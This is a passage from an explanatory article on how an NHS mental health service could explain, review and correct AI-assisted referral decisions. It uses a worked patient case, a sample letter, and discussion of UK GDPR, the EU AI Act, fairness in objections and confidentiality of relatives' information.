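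Leah's explanation could easily take that form: "Without the sentence about your neighbours, the program would have suggested the perinatal team." The word "actually" also matters because it rules out an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. UK courts don't have to follow either ruling, but they may take both into account.

The EU AI Act has a separate right to explanation, which applies even when a human makes the final decision. If a decision significantly affects a person and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only the high-risk uses that the Act names, not tools that are high-risk solely because they are medical devices, so it may not cover routine routing of patients to clinical teams. The postponement to December 2027 also applies to the rules that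 define high-risk systems, so the right will probably have little force before then.

### A letter to Leah

This is what the service could have sent on the Tuesday:

> Dear Leah, Your GP asked us to find the right team to help you. We have asked the early intervention team, which expects to see you in 12 days. It helps people who have started having frightening or confusing experiences. We chose this team mainly because your GP wrote that you are certain your neighbours are discussing you. We also considered the perinatal team, which helps women after a birth. Nothing in the letter suggested that you needed an urgent appointment. We used the letter your GP sent on Monday and our notes from when you were 17. If anything in them is wrong or missing, or has changed since, please tell us. A computer program read the letter and notes and suggested a team. A nurse read your GP's letter and made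 the decision. If you disagree, you can ring the number above, or ask your GP or someone you trust to ring. You will keep your appointment. A different clinician will look again and ring you by the end of the next working day. If you feel worse, or are worried about your safety or your baby's, please don't wait for us. Call 111 and choose the mental health option, or 999 in an emergency.

The letter gives the nurse's reasons because she made the decision. If the tool had decided alone, the letter would have to give the tool's reasons, and the service would need deletion tests to identify them. The letter doesn't include scores or mention language models or attention weights. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026) advises against technical explanations, which tend to make a decision harder to understand.

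The most useful sentence is probably the one that lists the documents reviewed. It is also the easiest to get wrong. With a template line such as "we reviewed your records", Leah would have had nothing to correct.

Software could draft the letter from the decision record, and a clinician could check it. Checking 60 letters a day at one minute each would take an hour. A text message or the NHS App would deliver the letter the same day, but some patients will need a phone call, an interpreter or an easy-read version.

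### From objection to fresh decision

Suppose Leah reads the letter on Wednesday and rings at 09:10. She says she told her GP that she was afraid to be alone with the baby, and asks why the letter doesn't mention it. The person who answers should treat this as new clinical information, not as a complaint, and pass it to a clinician at once.

A second nurse opens the referral. Following the ICO's advice on reviews, she considers both the basis for the first decision and what Leah has added. She finds the GP's second letter in the inbox, reads both letters and writes down "perinatal, urgent" before she looks at the tool. She then runs the tool on the complete file, and it gives the same result. She rings the perinatal team, which sees Leah on Friday, and then calls Leah to explain what changed. The decision record keeps both decisions, and the late letter goes to whoever maintains the hazard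 log.

Where the legal safeguards for automated decision-making (ADM) apply, a service has up to a month to act on a request, and two more months if the case is complex. Leah reached an emergency department on the eighth day, well before either deadline.

Staff should not uphold every objection. If Leah had rung only because the word "psychosis" on the team's web page upset her, the second nurse might have kept the decision and explained it better. But staff should not dismiss an objection just because the patient may be psychotic, since a person with a false belief about her neighbours can still be right about what she told her GP. Disputed opinions in the old notes are harder to settle than disputed facts. Leah can have a wrong date corrected, but a clinician's past opinion will usually stay on file, with her disagreement beside it.

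The service should record who objects as well as the outcome of each objection. Suppose the tool sends 20 patients in each of two groups to the wrong team, and ten patients object in the first group but only two in the second. If reviewers correct all 12 mistakes, ten patients in the first group and 18 in the second are still with the wrong team. The objections process has then created a gap between the groups, even though the tool made the same number of mistakes in each. Letting GPs, relatives and advocates object on a patient's behalf should narrow this gap.

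The ICO suggests monitoring how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. If reviewers change 12 of 40 contested decisions, the share of all decisions that are wrong may be lower than 30%, because patients with a good reason to object are more likely to do so.

If the trust refuses to review its decision, Leah can use the NHS complaints procedure and then go to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. She can also complain to the ICO about how the trust used her data, but she may not get a quick answer. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (June 2026) reported that critics had accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints.

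### Reasons that could hurt someone

The letter quotes what Leah's GP wrote about her neighbours without calling it a delusion. This wording is gentler and also more accurate, because nobody has assessed her. But many early intervention teams have "psychosis" in their full name, so anyone who looks the team up can find that out, however the letter is worded. A clinician could ring Leah first, which would also avoid the risk of her mother opening the envelope.

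When a patient asks for her records, a trust cannot by law withhold health information just because it may upset her. It can do so only if a health professional judges that disclosing the information would be likely to cause serious harm to her physical or mental health, or to someone else's.

Information from relatives is more difficult to share with the patient. Suppose Leah's mother had rung the team to say that Leah was taping over the electric sockets so the neighbours couldn't listen, and had begged the staff not to repeat it. The nurse needs to know this, and the tool might give it more weight than anything in the GP's letter. Leah's right to see her records doesn't automatically cover information that would identify another person as its source. The trust has to consider whether that person consents to disclosure, or whether disclosure would be reasonable without consent.

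Removing the mother's name would not protect her, because nobody else had seen the sockets. Even "information from someone close to you" would point to her, because she is staying in the flat. The nurse could ask the mother if she is willing to tell Leah herself, or the team could ask Leah open questions and might hear the same thing from her. Until then, the letter should give less detail. It can name the team and offer a conversation about the reasons, but it should not give poor sleep as the deciding reason if it was not.

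Software that drafts letters makes this kind of leak more likely, because it may pick the passage with the most weight regardless of who said it. Staff can mark confidential remarks when they enter them in the record. To test the safeguard, a service could plant 20 such remarks in invented records and search the drafts for the remarks or paraphrases of them.

Confidentiality also protects people who give false information. If a former partner in a custody dispute had rung and invented the same story, Leah could not have corrected it, because nobody would have told her about it. Before such a claim determines which team she sees, a clinician should look for other evidence to support it.
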